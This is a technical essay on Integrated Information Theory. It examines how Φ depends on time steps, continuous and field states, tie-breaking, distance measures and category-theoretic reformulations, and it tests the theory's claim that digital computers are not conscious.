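A fixed interval avoids these problems, but Φ then depends on the interval's length. Suppose a clock drives the two-bit copying loop. Over an interval without a tick, each bit keeps its value and affects only itself, so Φ is zero. Over an interval with one tick, the bits swap values and Φ is positive.

Over two ticks, each bit's value goes to the other bit and comes back. If we treat the two ticks as a single step, cutting the loop changes nothing and Φ is zero. If the cut adds noise at both ticks, the returning signal is lost and Kleiner and Tull's formula gives a Φ of 1. They redefine the repertoires but leave the cut as a change to a single step, so their definition doesn't determine which calculation is right. In continuous time, one would also have to decide how quickly the noise changes.

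IIT's rule of choosing the grain with the most integrated information applies to time too, and Albantakis and colleagues allow updates that take anything from minutes to microseconds. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for comparing systems at different grains, including units built from smaller ones. For the pair of bits with errors, choosing the time at which A has the largest φ over B would give about 2.7 seconds. This seems more sensible than an infinite time, but it would require a search outside Kleiner and Tull's algorithm. There might also be no largest φ to find. If a bit gradually loses its value, its φ over itself approaches 1/2 as the interval shrinks but never reaches it.

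Another approach uses more of the trajectory. In *Informational structures*, Esteban, Galadí and colleagues (2018) describe a network by differential equations and find its stable and unstable equilibria and the trajectories that connect them. They turn the strength of attraction and repulsion at each equilibrium into probabilities for past and future states. One example has two units and four equilibria, of which one is stable. Every starting state with both units active leads to the stable equilibrium, so the limit would not distinguish these states, but the map of all four equilibria still shows how the system can get there. For a network of four units, they calculate a φ of about 0.0002 on the cause side. They call their version preliminary. It covers only the mechanism made up of all the units, and they acknowledge that the strengths could be calculated in other ways.

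Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, compares whole paths over a finite period. The baseline is the most even distribution over paths consistent with the known constraints, and information is the deviation of the actual dynamics from this baseline. Kearney derives the repertoires of IIT 3.0 from this principle. The method doesn't need an infinite limit, but it still requires a choice of period length.

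### States without bounds

Version 3.0's uniform baseline cannot exist for a voltage with no upper or lower bound. If we divide the voltage's range into one-millivolt intervals of equal probability, the total is zero when each probability is zero and infinite when each is positive, but it must be 1. A uniform baseline can exist for a voltage confined to a fixed range.

Kleiner and Tull replace the uniform probability distribution with a uniform *measure*, such as length, which gives every interval a size even though the whole line is infinitely long. They then average only over a "sufficiently large" neighbourhood of finite size around the present state.

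The size of the neighbourhood affects φ. Suppose A and B copy each other's voltage at each step, so A's present voltage determines B's next voltage exactly. After a split, we average over every voltage within L millivolts of A's present one, so B's next voltage differs from A's present voltage by L/2 on average. A's φ is therefore L/2, which grows without limit as the neighbourhood grows.

The neighbourhood also surrounds the actual state of units that the algorithm is supposed to treat as unknown, so the baseline contains information about them. Barrett and Mediano insist on a uniform prior because any other choice would bring in arbitrary information held by an observer.

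A measure is also uniform only in particular coordinates. Suppose the concentration of a chemical lies between 1 and 100. If the measure is uniform in the concentration, values below 10 account for 9% of the range. If it is uniform in the logarithm, they account for half. Kleiner and Tull say that all relevant classical systems have a standard uniform measure. In classical mechanics, volume in the space of positions and momenta is a good candidate for a closed system of particles, because the motion preserves it. The standard measure for a neuron's membrane voltage considered by itself is less clear.

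The distance between distributions also has to change. The earth mover's distance requires distributions with a finite average distance from any given state, and some distributions on an unbounded range don't have one. For these, Kleiner and Tull use a measure of the total difference between two distributions, which is at most 2 when both are probability distributions. Switching measures can make the distance jump suddenly. Two definite voltages 1,000 millivolts apart have an earth mover's distance of 1,000, but if we give the second a one-in-a-billion chance of coming from a distribution with an infinite average distance, the distance falls to 2.

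With continuous states, we also have to choose how to measure the distance between two individual states. If A differs by 3 millivolts and B by 4, the overall difference could be 7, 5 or 4, depending on whether we add the differences, use Pythagoras's theorem or take the larger one. Kleiner and Tull's idea of matching the distance to how alike experiences feel could settle such choices, and they consider this feasible for colours.

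They offer these definitions to show that new repertoires can remove some of the theory's restrictions without changing the algorithm, but say that the definitions are not "satisfying as a general definition of IIT".

### What a field lacks

Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT needs formulas that apply to continuous fields if it is to agree with fundamental physics. Replacing bits with voltages would not be enough, because the theory would still start from separate units.

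On this view, neurons matter because they sustain complex patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. Barrett argues that other fields are poor candidates because the strong and weak forces hardly reach beyond an atomic nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it cannot build complex structures by itself. He adds that the formula must give the same answer whatever units of measurement or coordinate axes an observer uses. Barrett and Mediano point out that such a formula would also remove the need to search through different ways of dividing a system into units and states.

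Kleiner and Tull's general definition allows the states of a system to be field configurations. But their uniform measure does not carry over, because it has to give some neighbourhood of each state a finite, positive size. A field can vary in infinitely many independent directions, so in the space of its configurations, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one for each direction. A uniform measure must give all these small balls the same size, so either the large ball has infinite size or the small ones have size zero. There is therefore no suitable neighbourhood to average over.

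The general definition also requires a finite number of subsystems, but a field can be divided into regions in infinitely many ways. Φ sums a cut's effects on every mechanism, so with infinitely many mechanisms the total may be infinite. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* reports a similar objection, that IIT's measures tend to infinity when applied to continuous fields without a fixed grain.

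Searching for the weakest cut could have the opposite effect. If influences travel only between neighbouring points, isolating a ball of radius r severs only the influences that cross its surface, whose area is 4πr². As the ball shrinks, the damage might approach zero without any cut being the weakest. The fixed labels that Kleiner and Tull suggest for infinitely many subsystems would not solve either problem. One would also have to replace the sum with an integral and decide how to weight each region.

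A field also can't be divided into parts whose states can be set independently. The field in one region must be consistent with the field next to it. In electromagnetism, the field on a closed surface also determines the total electric charge inside. We therefore cannot fix the field in one region and average over every conceivable state of the rest, which the repertoires require.

We could divide space into a grid and record the average field in each cell. This would satisfy the general definition, but the result could depend on the size of the cells and the number of field levels we distinguish. For example, if one cell exactly copies another and we distinguish n equally likely levels, version 4.0 gives the effect a φ of log₂ n ibits, which grows without limit as n increases. If the copying is noisy, levels much finer than the noise spread the effect over many outcomes and reduce φ, so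 there may be a best grain. Barrett and Mediano suggest Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a system is, as a possible model. It takes all possible grains into account and has a well-defined value for any ergodic system, roughly one whose long-run statistics do not depend on where it starts.

The success of field theories doesn't by itself prove that consciousness belongs to fields. Neurons could still be the right units if their coarser description has more integrated information, but showing this requires calculating the field's integrated information too. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* questions whether physics at a scale of 10⁻³⁵ metres is relevant to what experience is like, even if spacetime is discrete at that scale.

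Barrett and colleagues do not know whether any revision can make the algorithm well defined and compatible with fundamental physics. A field formula would still need a way to determine where one conscious system ends and another begins. Barrett and Mediano think this requires a standard distance between configurations, and they consider that problem harder than those of unbounded states and memory.

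## Checking that the result is unique

Kleiner and Tull's algorithm searches for a core twice, first among the purviews of each mechanism and then among the subsystems that might be conscious. If no candidate has the highest φ, which can happen when there are infinitely many candidates, their definition makes the empty system the core. The definition has no rule for candidates that tie for the highest φ. Kleiner and Tull acknowledge that ties can occur in both the classical and quantum theories, and that the choice between tied cores can change Φ a great deal. Ties are common in networks of simple gates. Of Hanson and Walker's ten examples, only the copying loop had a single Φ.

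### A tie between two purviews

We can produce a tie by changing one gate in the two-bit copying loop. B still copies A, but A now takes the XOR of both units:

a′ = a XOR b, b′ = a.

This is the COPY-XOR gate with its outputs fed back in as inputs. Suppose A is on and B is off. Then A was off and B was on one step ago, and both will be on one step from now. With the repertoires of version 3.0, the mechanisms have these cores:

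| Mechanism | Core cause | Core effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B differed | B will be on | 1/2 |
| B | A was off | none | 0 |
| A and B | A was off and B was on | A will be on, *or* both will be on | 1/2 |

The last row contains a tie. A and B together determine that A will be on, but either alone leaves A equally likely to be on or off, so any split moves the repertoire by 1/2. If we add B to the purview, the repertoire becomes "both will be on". The weakest split now loses either A's next state or B's, and either loss also moves the repertoire by 1/2, so the two purviews have the same φ but different repertoires.

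A one-way cut in either direction destroys both concepts. Under the original rule of version 3.0, their φ moves to the null concept, which here assigns equal probability to every state.

| Core effect of the pair | Loss of A's concept | Loss of the pair's concept | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3/4 | 5/4 |
| A and B | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 1/2 × (1 + 1) = 1 | 3/2 |

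The same system in the same state therefore has a Φ of 5/4 or 3/2, depending on the choice, and the contents of its experience also differ. In a larger network, the choice could also affect which units are conscious. For example, if an overlapping subsystem had a Φ of 1.4, its Φ would be higher than this pair's under one choice and lower under the other.

Kleiner and Tull's own distance formula doesn't make the result unique. It gives 3/4 if the core effect is A alone, but either 3/4 or 1 if the core effect is both units. This is because a cut can leave the pair with a φ of zero over several purviews, and the distance depends on which purview's repertoire is used.

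### The tie-breaking rules of version 4.0

Version 4.0 settles some ties by taking a maximum. According to *System Integrated Information* (2022), if a system specifies two cause or effect states equally strongly, we take the one that gives the higher φ_s, and we treat tied partitions in a similar way. The justification is a "principle of maximal existence", by which the candidate that exists most is the one that exists. Because a maximum has only one value, the rule always fixes φ_s, but two states could still share that value.

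When purviews tie, Albantakis and colleagues generally choose the one that supports the most relations with other distinctions, which tends to be the larger one. In the XOR example, this rule selects both units. "B will be on" overlaps with other causes and effects that include B being on, whereas "A will be on" overlaps with none.

This breaks the tie in the example, but it doesn't break every tie. The number of relations also depends on the purviews of the other distinctions, which may be tied too. Ten mechanisms with two tied purviews each would give 1,024 combinations to compare. If swapping two units leaves a network unchanged, purviews that the swap exchanges support the same number of relations, so no rule based on causal structure could distinguish them.

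Preferring larger purviews also makes Φ jump. Suppose B makes a copying error once in a million steps. In the version 3.0 calculation, adding B to the purview then lowers φ very slightly, so A alone is the core effect and Φ is just under 5/4. If B copies perfectly, preferring the larger purview gives Φ = 3/2.

The rule is stricter for whole systems. If two overlapping systems tie for the highest φ_s, Albantakis and colleagues say that neither meets the exclusion postulate, and they take the next best system that is unique. Suppose the pairs AB and BC both score 0.2 and the trio ABC scores 0.1. The trio is then the complex. If AB's score rose by a billionth, AB would become the complex, and C would no longer be part of it. Exact ties are presumably rare in noisy physical systems, so this may seldom matter in practice, but it is odd for a theory of what exists to make C's place in an experience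 depend on whether two numbers are exactly equal.

### Choosing a distance

Φ also depends on how we measure the distance between repertoires. If we replace the earth mover's distance with the distance from IIT(Class), the XOR system's Φ changes from 5/4 or 3/2 to 9/8 or 5/4. The copying loop has a Φ of 1 with either distance, so the ratio between the two systems' Φ values also changes.

The official measure has changed several times. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) compares successive versions on pairs of deterministic units. The table gives the integrated information on the cause side, averaged over all states. The last column gives Griffith's alternative, which is based on *synergy*, the information that two sources provide together beyond what they provide separately.

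| Network | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| One XOR, one copy | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| One AND, one copy | 2.207 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| One AND, one OR | 1.623 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |

The table shows that measures with the same motivation can rank four tiny networks in quite different orders. It does not isolate the effect of the choice of distance, because these versions also differ in other ways. Griffith objects to giving the copying loop a high score because no part of it combines information, and doubts that a brain whose two identical hemispheres only copied each other's states would have a single experience.

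Kleiner and Tull propose matching the distance to how alike experiences feel. This could settle the choice of distance, at least for colour, where people can compare patches and researchers can fit a formula to the comparisons. It would also give the distance a meaning, which the earth mover's distance lacks. But the algorithm mostly measures distances between things that nobody experiences. φ compares repertoires, which are only ingredients of an experience, and Φ compares an intact system with a cut one. When a cut destroys every concept in the copying loop, no second experience remains to compare with the first.

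Choosing a distance to match someone's similarity reports also risks circularity. We need to know which Q-shapes correspond to seeing red and seeing orange, but finding them means running the algorithm on the person's brain, and the algorithm needs a distance to select the cores. One could avoid the circularity by calibrating the distance, which means trying many distances, computing the Q-shapes for each, and keeping one whose results agree with the reports. But there might be no such distance, or several, and the reports could no longer serve as evidence for the theory.

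Reports of similarity may also contain too little information. Suppose people can say only which of two pairs of experiences is more alike. Squaring every distance would preserve all their answers, but it can change which cut is weakest. If one cut moves two equally weighted concepts by 3 each and another moves a single concept by 5, the totals are 6 and 5, so the second cut is weaker. After squaring, the totals are 18 and 25, and the first is weaker. To determine Φ, people would have to judge how many times greater one difference is than another. Such judgements are hard even for colours, and it's unclear what they would mean for the difference between a colour and a smell, or for an animal that cannot report.

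### Limits and universal properties

Kleiner and Tull suggest another approach in a footnote. Category theory has well-developed methods for defining objects so that they are unique. It might be possible to use these methods to rewrite the algorithm without requiring every experience space to have a metric.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows compose, and every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, use sets as a simple example, with an arrow from V to U whenever V lies inside U. The intersection of {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} is {2, 3}. It lies inside both sets, and every other set that lies inside both also lies inside {2, 3}. This second condition is a *universal property*, which describes the intersection entirely by its arrows to and from other objects. An object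 defined in this way from a pattern of other objects is a *limit*, so {2, 3} is the limit of the two sets.

Two different sets cannot tie as the limit, because if both had the universal property, each would contain the other and they would be equal. In a general category, two limits of the same pattern may differ, but exactly one reversible arrow between them is compatible with their arrows to the pattern.

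A *functor* is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and respects composition. For example, one functor sends every set U to U ∩ {2, 3}. If V lies inside U, then V ∩ {2, 3} lies inside U ∩ {2, 3}, so every arrow goes to an arrow.

A universal property guarantees uniqueness but not existence. Suppose we define the core as the tied purview that contains all the others. In the XOR example, this is A and B together. But if the tied purviews were A alone and B alone, neither would contain the other, so there would be no core rather than two candidates for it.

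### What a functor would require

Tull and Kleiner propose that the systems of a generalised IIT should form a category, and that the theory should be a functor from it to a category of spaces of experience. They expect this would require changing the algorithm, which they say is not well-defined as it stands. They do not construct the functor, but we can work out what it would have to do for the simplest arrow, the inclusion of a subsystem M in a system S.

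First, it needs a map from M's space of experiences to S's. The existing construction provides one by filling in the missing units with noise. Adding them in two stages gives the same result as adding them all at once, so the maps compose.

One would naturally also require this map to send the experience M actually has to the experience S actually has. Taking a maximum breaks this condition. Let S consist of two unconnected pairs, a copying loop AB with a Φ of 1 and an XOR pair CD with a Φ of at least 5/4. The whole has a Φ of zero, because a cut between the pairs changes nothing, so CD is the major complex. The condition holds for the inclusion of CD in S. It fails for the inclusion of AB, because AB has an experience about A and B, while the algorithm assigns S an experience about C and D. Adding CD changes which pair is the major complex without changing anything about AB.

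The quantity of consciousness, Φ, satisfies a weaker condition. Every subsystem of M is also a subsystem of S, so if all the units are in definite states, the maximum for S is at least as high as the maximum for M. Φ is therefore a functor to the numbers ordered by size, but the assignment of each system to the subsystem where its maximum occurs is not functorial.

Before that step, the algorithm produces a list of Q-shapes, one for every subsystem. If we take the list for S and delete everything outside M, we get the list for M, provided that we resolve ties the same way each time. This is a functor with its arrows reversed, since it goes from the larger system to the smaller. One could make IIT functorial by stopping there and treating the whole list as the output, but this would give up the exclusion postulate, which says that overlapping systems cannot all be conscious. The conflict therefore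 comes from the theory and not just the algorithm. IIT holds that a system's experience depends on whether a more integrated system overlaps with it, and a functor that respects every inclusion would not allow this.

Ties are a problem even for the simplest arrows. Renaming a system's units is a reversible arrow, so it should rename the units in the experience and change nothing else. A program that breaks ties by taking the alphabetically first purview violates this requirement. In the XOR example, the units' names could then affect the value of Φ.

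### An order on decompositions

Tull and Kleiner take a first step towards a categorical account of integration by ordering a system's decompositions. A decomposition (A, A′) comes below (B, B′) if moving some part C from A′ to A turns it into (B, B′). For three units X, Y and Z, the split of X from YZ comes below the split of XY from Z, with Y as the part that moves. The split of X from YZ is neither below nor above the split of Y from XZ.

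They prove that this is a partial order once we identify decompositions that differ only by reversible changes within each part. The two trivial decompositions are at the top and bottom, and swapping the two parts of every decomposition reverses the order. They also prove that each part sits inside the whole, in the sense that if we add noise in place of the other part and then discard it, we get back the original part.

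These results hold in any process theory with suitable noise and discarding, so they apply to both classical and quantum systems, but they do not yet remove any ties. Tull and Kleiner again define the integration of a family of processes as the smallest distance over all decompositions. They do not use the order to find that minimum, and anyone using the definition still has to supply the distance.

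### Relating categories of experience to IIT

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Shigeru Taguchi and Hayato Saigo started from experience instead of the algorithm. In 2016 they argued that IIT asserts too much at once when it identifies an experience with a structure of information. They proposed describing experience as one category and information as another, then testing how closely the two correspond. A functor between them would show that relations among experiences have counterparts among the informational structures. Their proposal was a research programme that left the two categories to be worked out. *Mathematics and the Brain* (2019) continues it by reviewing how such tools might help neuroscience do more than find brain activity that accompanies experience.

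Phillips and Tsuchiya are more specific, matching each of IIT's axioms with a universal property or a related construction. Their main example is the experience of space, such as a view of the night sky, in which one can pick out spots that overlap, join together or lie inside one another. Spots correspond to sets, overlaps to intersections and joined spots to unions. A union has the universal property of an intersection with the arrows reversed. They concede that this example relies mostly on the composition axiom, which says that experience has structure.

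Phillips and Tsuchiya distinguish the other axioms using *presheaves*, which assign data to regions and specify how the data for a larger region restrict to a smaller one. The list of Q-shapes above has this form. Their example is the saying about a red sky at night and in the morning. In the evening the west is red and the east is black, and in the morning the colours are reversed. The presheaf contains these two combinations but not "both red" or "both black". If it contained every combination of compatible local data exactly once, it would be a *sheaf*, and the parts would determine the whole. They connect the failure to be a sheaf with integration.

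The comparison captures the idea that a whole can be more than a collection of its parts, but it covers correlation as well as causation. For example, two unconnected clocks that always agree also produce a presheaf with missing combinations, though they have no integrated information under version 3.0 of the theory.

They also treat IIT's maxima and minima as instances of universal properties, since the greatest element of an ordered set has a universal property. This gives the wrong kind of uniqueness when there are ties. Suppose we draw an arrow from one purview to another whenever the second has at least as high a φ. Tied purviews then have arrows in both directions, which makes them equivalent in the category. In the XOR example, A alone and A with B would count as the same core, although one gives a Φ of 5/4 and the other 3/2. To be useful here, the arrows would have to preserve the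 repertoires as well as their φ.

Phillips and Tsuchiya rely on established theorems, but the match between those theorems and IIT is a proposal. They describe their table of correspondences as "neither definitive, nor prescriptive", say little about the postulates, and prove nothing about when Φ is unique.

Camilo Signorelli, Quanlong Wang and Bob Coecke take experience as primitive and use process-theory diagrams to reason about its features, such as unity and privacy. Since they do not derive experience from a physical system, they need neither a Φ nor a core.

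Two recent works also use categorical language without constructing the functor that Tull and Kleiner proposed. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) models how information passes from many unconscious processes into a much smaller short-term memory, and studies the universal properties of this passage. *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) looks for features that stay the same while a human or a computer perceives and acts. It uses a colimit, which is a limit with the arrows reversed, to describe where loops of perception and action come together. The functor and the colimit each belong to a new model of the mind, so neither provides a unique core for IIT's algorithm.

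## Testing a verdict about a digital computer

Tononi and his colleagues have long argued that a conventional computer would have little or no consciousness, whatever program it ran. The claim is still current. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be", a *Nature* article from the same year by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi. We can use Kleiner and Tull's definition to ask how much of IIT's verdict on computers comes from the general algorithm and how much from the ingredients specific to a particular version of the theory.

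The algorithm alone doesn't determine a verdict about any computer. The definition permits a cut that changes nothing, which makes every Φ zero with the usual distances. It also permits a "distance" of 1 between any two elements, including an element and itself. Every split then counts as a loss, so any system with at least one real split has a positive Φ, provided that its repertoires have a positive intensity. Nobody would seriously propose either choice, but Kleiner and Tull deliberately assume so little that both are allowed. Testing a verdict therefore means identifying the choices it depends on and checking whether IIT gives a reason for making them.

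### A procedure

The first step is to state the verdict precisely, because "the computer is not conscious" could mean that the machine as a whole has a Φ of zero, that no part of it has a positive Φ, or that its parts have only a little Φ. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

The next step is to write down the six choices that produced the verdict.

| Choice | What to specify | Some alternatives |
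|---|---|---|
| Units | the basic parts | transistors, logic gates, registers |
| Time step | how long one update lasts | a gate's delay, a clock cycle |
| Decompositions | the allowed ways of dividing the system's states | by wire, or by combinations such as parity |
| Cut | what noise replaces | influence in one direction or both |
| Repertoires | how a mechanism constrains a purview | unit by unit, or all at once |
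| Distance | how to measure a loss | earth mover's distance, intrinsic difference |

We then change one choice, keep the other five fixed, and run the calculation again. If the verdict changes, it depends on that choice, and we can look for a reason in the theory to prefer one option. Since version 4.0 also changed the algorithm, the version of the theory is a seventh choice to vary.

This test can mislead because two changes may cancel, as they did for the pair of swapping qubits, where Kleiner and Tull's printed formulas gave the published value by accident. A verdict that survives every change tried so far may also fail under the next one. A claim about all computers therefore needs a proof, such as the argument that a one-way cut always gives zero for a network whose signals travel only forwards.

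### Two counters with the same cycle

A two-bit counter is small enough to test by hand. It steps through four states and starts again. An engineer could build it in at least two ways:

binary counter: a′ = a XOR b, b′ = NOT b

Gray-code counter: a′ = b, b′ = NOT a.

A Gray code is a way of numbering states so that only one bit changes at each step.

| State | Binary counter (a, b) | Gray-code counter (a, b) |
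|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the binary counter, b flips at every step regardless of a. A one-way cut from a to b therefore has no effect, and version 3.0 gives the whole counter a Φ of 0. In the Gray-code counter, each bit determines the other's next state. Its repertoires are the same as the copying loop's with some "on" and "off" labels swapped, so its Φ is also 1.

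In process-theory terms, the two counters share one object S with four elements and one process T that moves each element to the next. Each counter corresponds to a different isomorphism from S to a pair of bits. Both isomorphisms only rename the four states, so they are causal and co-causal, as Tull and Kleiner require. The first bit is the same in both counters, and the second bit of the Gray-code counter is the parity of the binary counter's two bits.

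Computing the parity takes both bits, so these decompositions differ by more than a reversible change within each part and count as different. The two counters are the systems (S, D₁, T) and (S, D₂, T), which differ only in the decomposition set. The only other way to describe the four states as two bits uses b and the parity. There, b again flips regardless of the other bit, so two of the three descriptions give zero.

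Changing the other ingredients produces this table. The values are for the whole counter and are the same in all four states.

| Ingredients | Binary counter | Gray-code counter |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 3.0 with Kleiner and Tull's distance | 0 | 1/2 |
| Version 3.0 with symmetric cuts | 3/4 or 1 | 1 |
| Version 3.0 with two updates as one time step | 0 | 0 |
| IIT(Class) | at least 1/2 | 1 |

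With symmetric cuts, the binary counter qualifies as conscious under the theory. It has two concepts, one for b, which determines its own past and future, and one for the pair of a and b, which together determine the next value of a. A symmetric cut has to remove b's influence on a, and this destroys the pair's concept. The loss is either 3/4 or 1, depending on which of two tied core effects is chosen.

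The longer time step makes both counters unconscious. After two updates, each bit of the Gray-code counter has flipped. In the binary counter, a has flipped and b has returned to its original value. On that time scale, neither bit affects the other in either counter.

Version 4.0's 2023 measure keeps the contrast between the two counters as wholes, with a φ_s of 0 for the binary counter and 2 ibits for the Gray-code counter. But version 4.0 also allows a single unit to be a complex, which complicates the verdict. In the binary counter, b is a complex by itself, with a φ_s of 1, and so is a, once we take the state of b as given. The difference in wiring therefore changes the number of tiny conscious systems, from one in the Gray-code counter to two in the binary counter.

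The amounts of Φ are also closer than the word "unconscious" suggests. The Gray-code counter has two distinctions worth 1 ibit each. The cause and effect of each distinction concern the same unit in opposite states, so there are no relations, and Φ is 2. In the binary counter, b was in the same state one step ago as it will be one step from now, so b's single distinction is related to itself, and b alone has a Φ of 2. The other bit, a, has a Φ of 1.

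Under the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues, both counters and all their parts have a φ_s of zero because they are deterministic. If each unit instead updates wrongly one time in ten, the counters differ again, with a φ_s of about 0.30 for the Gray-code counter and still 0 for the binary counter as a whole.

With an error rate of one in a million, the Gray-code counter's φ_s is about 0.000003. This is positive and no overlapping system has a higher value, so the pair is a complex. The revision leaves the values of distinctions unchanged, so Φ is close to 2. An error rate of one in a million is therefore enough to change the verdict from no consciousness to a Φ of about 2. This matters for real machines because engineers usually model logic gates as deterministic, but physical gates aren't.

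### Feed-forward copies of integrated systems

The counters are an instance of a more general construction. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) aim to find a feed-forward system that has the same number of states as an integrated one and moves through them in the same pattern. A philosophical zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experience. Earlier feed-forward copies were usually larger than the originals, so it remained possible that Φ measured how efficient a system was.

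The method is to look for a division of a system's states into two equal blocks so that all the states in a block move to the same block. The system's next block then depends only on its current one, so a single bit can record the block without input from the other bits. Halving each block under the same condition gives a second bit that depends only on itself and the first, and so on. In the four-state cycle, the system alternates between the blocks {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and bit b of the binary counter records which block it is in.

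In one of Hanson and Walker's examples, unit a takes the AND of both units and unit b takes the OR. Three of the four states stay the same, and the fourth, with a on and b off, changes to a off and b on. Each unit receives input from the other, and Φ is positive. Relabelling the states gives a system in which one unit copies itself and the other takes the OR of both, so influence runs in one direction and Φ is zero. They do the same for a network of two XNOR gates and an XOR gate, where an XNOR gate switches on if its inputs match. The relabelled version has one unit that flips itself, one that copies itself, and a third that copies the second.

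Some systems have no copy of this kind. One is the earlier pair of bits in which the first bit copies the second, and the second takes the XOR of both. One of its four states never changes, and the other three form a cycle. No division of these states into two pairs meets the condition. All three ways of describing them as two bits give the same wiring, with one copy and one XOR. The system's integration therefore doesn't depend on how we encode its states, unlike that of the Gray-code counter.

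Hanson and Walker make a stronger claim for copies that may be larger than the original. They cite the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which simpler components connected in one direction can reproduce any finite machine, and infer that every system with a positive Φ has a feed-forward counterpart with a Φ of zero. Their inference depends on what counts as a unit. Suppose every unit is a bit that can take input only from itself and earlier bits. Once the network settles into a cycle, the first bit repeats every one or two steps, and each later bit either keeps the combined period of the bits before it or doubles it. The network's period is therefore a power of two, so no such network of any size can reproduce a cycle of three states.

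The theorem avoids this by using a component with three states. The copy is feed-forward if that component counts as a single basic unit, but building the component out of bits reintroduces feedback inside it.

### Encoding or wiring?

Hanson and Walker argue that such examples show Φ depends on an arbitrary encoding. The integrated system and its copy perform the same computation with the same number of states, and in their examples the only input is the passage of time, so neither internal encoding is better suited to the environment. Any extra experience in the system with the higher Φ would make no difference to how its states follow one another. Natural selection could favour the computations that happen to come with Φ, but not Φ itself. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should depend only on the pattern of transitions between states.

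Kleiner and Tull's definition can meet this demand because it allows any finite decomposition set, so we could put all three descriptions of the four-state cycle into D. The two counters would then be the same system and have the same Φ. With one-way cuts, that Φ would be zero, because one of the available cuts separates b from the rest and changes nothing. But the copying loop, the theory's simplest example of a conscious system, would also have zero Φ and no longer count as conscious, because a description that uses parity makes it feed-forward.

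Defenders of IIT reply that the circuits differ physically and that the theory measures this difference. Albantakis and colleagues compare three three-bit circuits, each of which could run a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. All three step through the same cycle of eight states. The first two are the three-unit networks described earlier, which have the same φ_s but very different values of Φ. In the third, one unit drives the other two but receives no input from them, so the whole circuit has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into three small complexes. Albantakis and colleagues regard the circuits as functionally equivalent but different in what they are.

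An engineer with a probe could confirm that the two chips differ by forcing a to flip between two steps. The flip doesn't affect the next value of b in the binary counter, but it changes that value in the Gray-code counter. The chips are wired differently, so the critics are wrong if they mean that only our labels differ.

The probe does not determine which variables are the units, however. In the Gray-code circuit, flipping b changes the parity but not a, and flipping both wires changes a but not the parity. Anyone who can set every wire can therefore perform every intervention that the other description requires. To favour the wires, defenders need the further premise that each unit is a separate piece of matter. Parity fails this condition because it depends partly on the wire that carries a.

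That premise is reasonable for gates on a chip. It is harder to apply to a field or to entangled qubits, whose separate pieces are less clear. The general algorithm does not provide the premise, so the verdict on the counters depends on a formal choice, though the theory's defenders have a physical argument for that choice.

### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2025) gives the most detailed argument for IIT's negative verdict on computers. It compares a small network with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. If functional equivalence were enough for equivalent experience, the two should have similar cause–effect structures.

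*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 117-unit computer that simulates a target network of four units, P, Q, R and S. The computer's data registers hold the simulated states of the four units, and its program registers hold the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one. Buffers hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, and its simulated states follow the target's sequence indefinitely.

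The target forms a single complex of four units, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero. It breaks up into 24 smaller complexes, each with a lower Φ (6 or less) than the ring of six noisy copying units, and this holds across the computer's states.

They then replaced the target with another four-unit network, wired to follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells from their neighbours' states. The new target had a very different cause–effect structure from the old one, but the computer, reprogrammed to simulate it, had much the same small structures as before.

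Marshall and colleagues say that one can extend the same architecture beyond 117 units to simulate systems of any size, and that the features that break it up would remain. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brain, without having our experience. Tononi and Koch had already made this point by analogy in *Consciousness* (2015), where they wrote that a computer that simulates a giant star does not bend spacetime around itself.

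"Not conscious" is a loose description of these results. According to *AI and Consciousness*, IIT implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, and that we could easily design others with as much consciousness as we liked. This fits the 24 small complexes better than "not conscious" does, but none of them is the program or the whole machine. If "the AI system" means whatever carries on the conversation, the calculation gives no reason to think it has an experience.

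### What the computer's verdict relies on

| Choice | In the published calculation | What happens with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Units and time step | 117 binary units, one update at a time | coarser grains also fail to match the target |
| Decompositions | sets of units | no published result |
| Cut | one-way | no published result for symmetric cuts |
| Repertoires and distance | version 4.0 | the 2025 revision would remove the contrast |

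Of these choices, the grain has had the most attention. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) showed that a system can have a higher Φ when we group its parts into larger units and ignore what goes on inside them. One could therefore object that gates are the wrong level, and that registers or whole processors would reveal the target's structure. The 2025 summary gives two reasons why they don't. The groups of gates that satisfy IIT's requirements for a unit do not correspond to the parts that carry out the simulated function, and the bottlenecks remain at the coarser grain.

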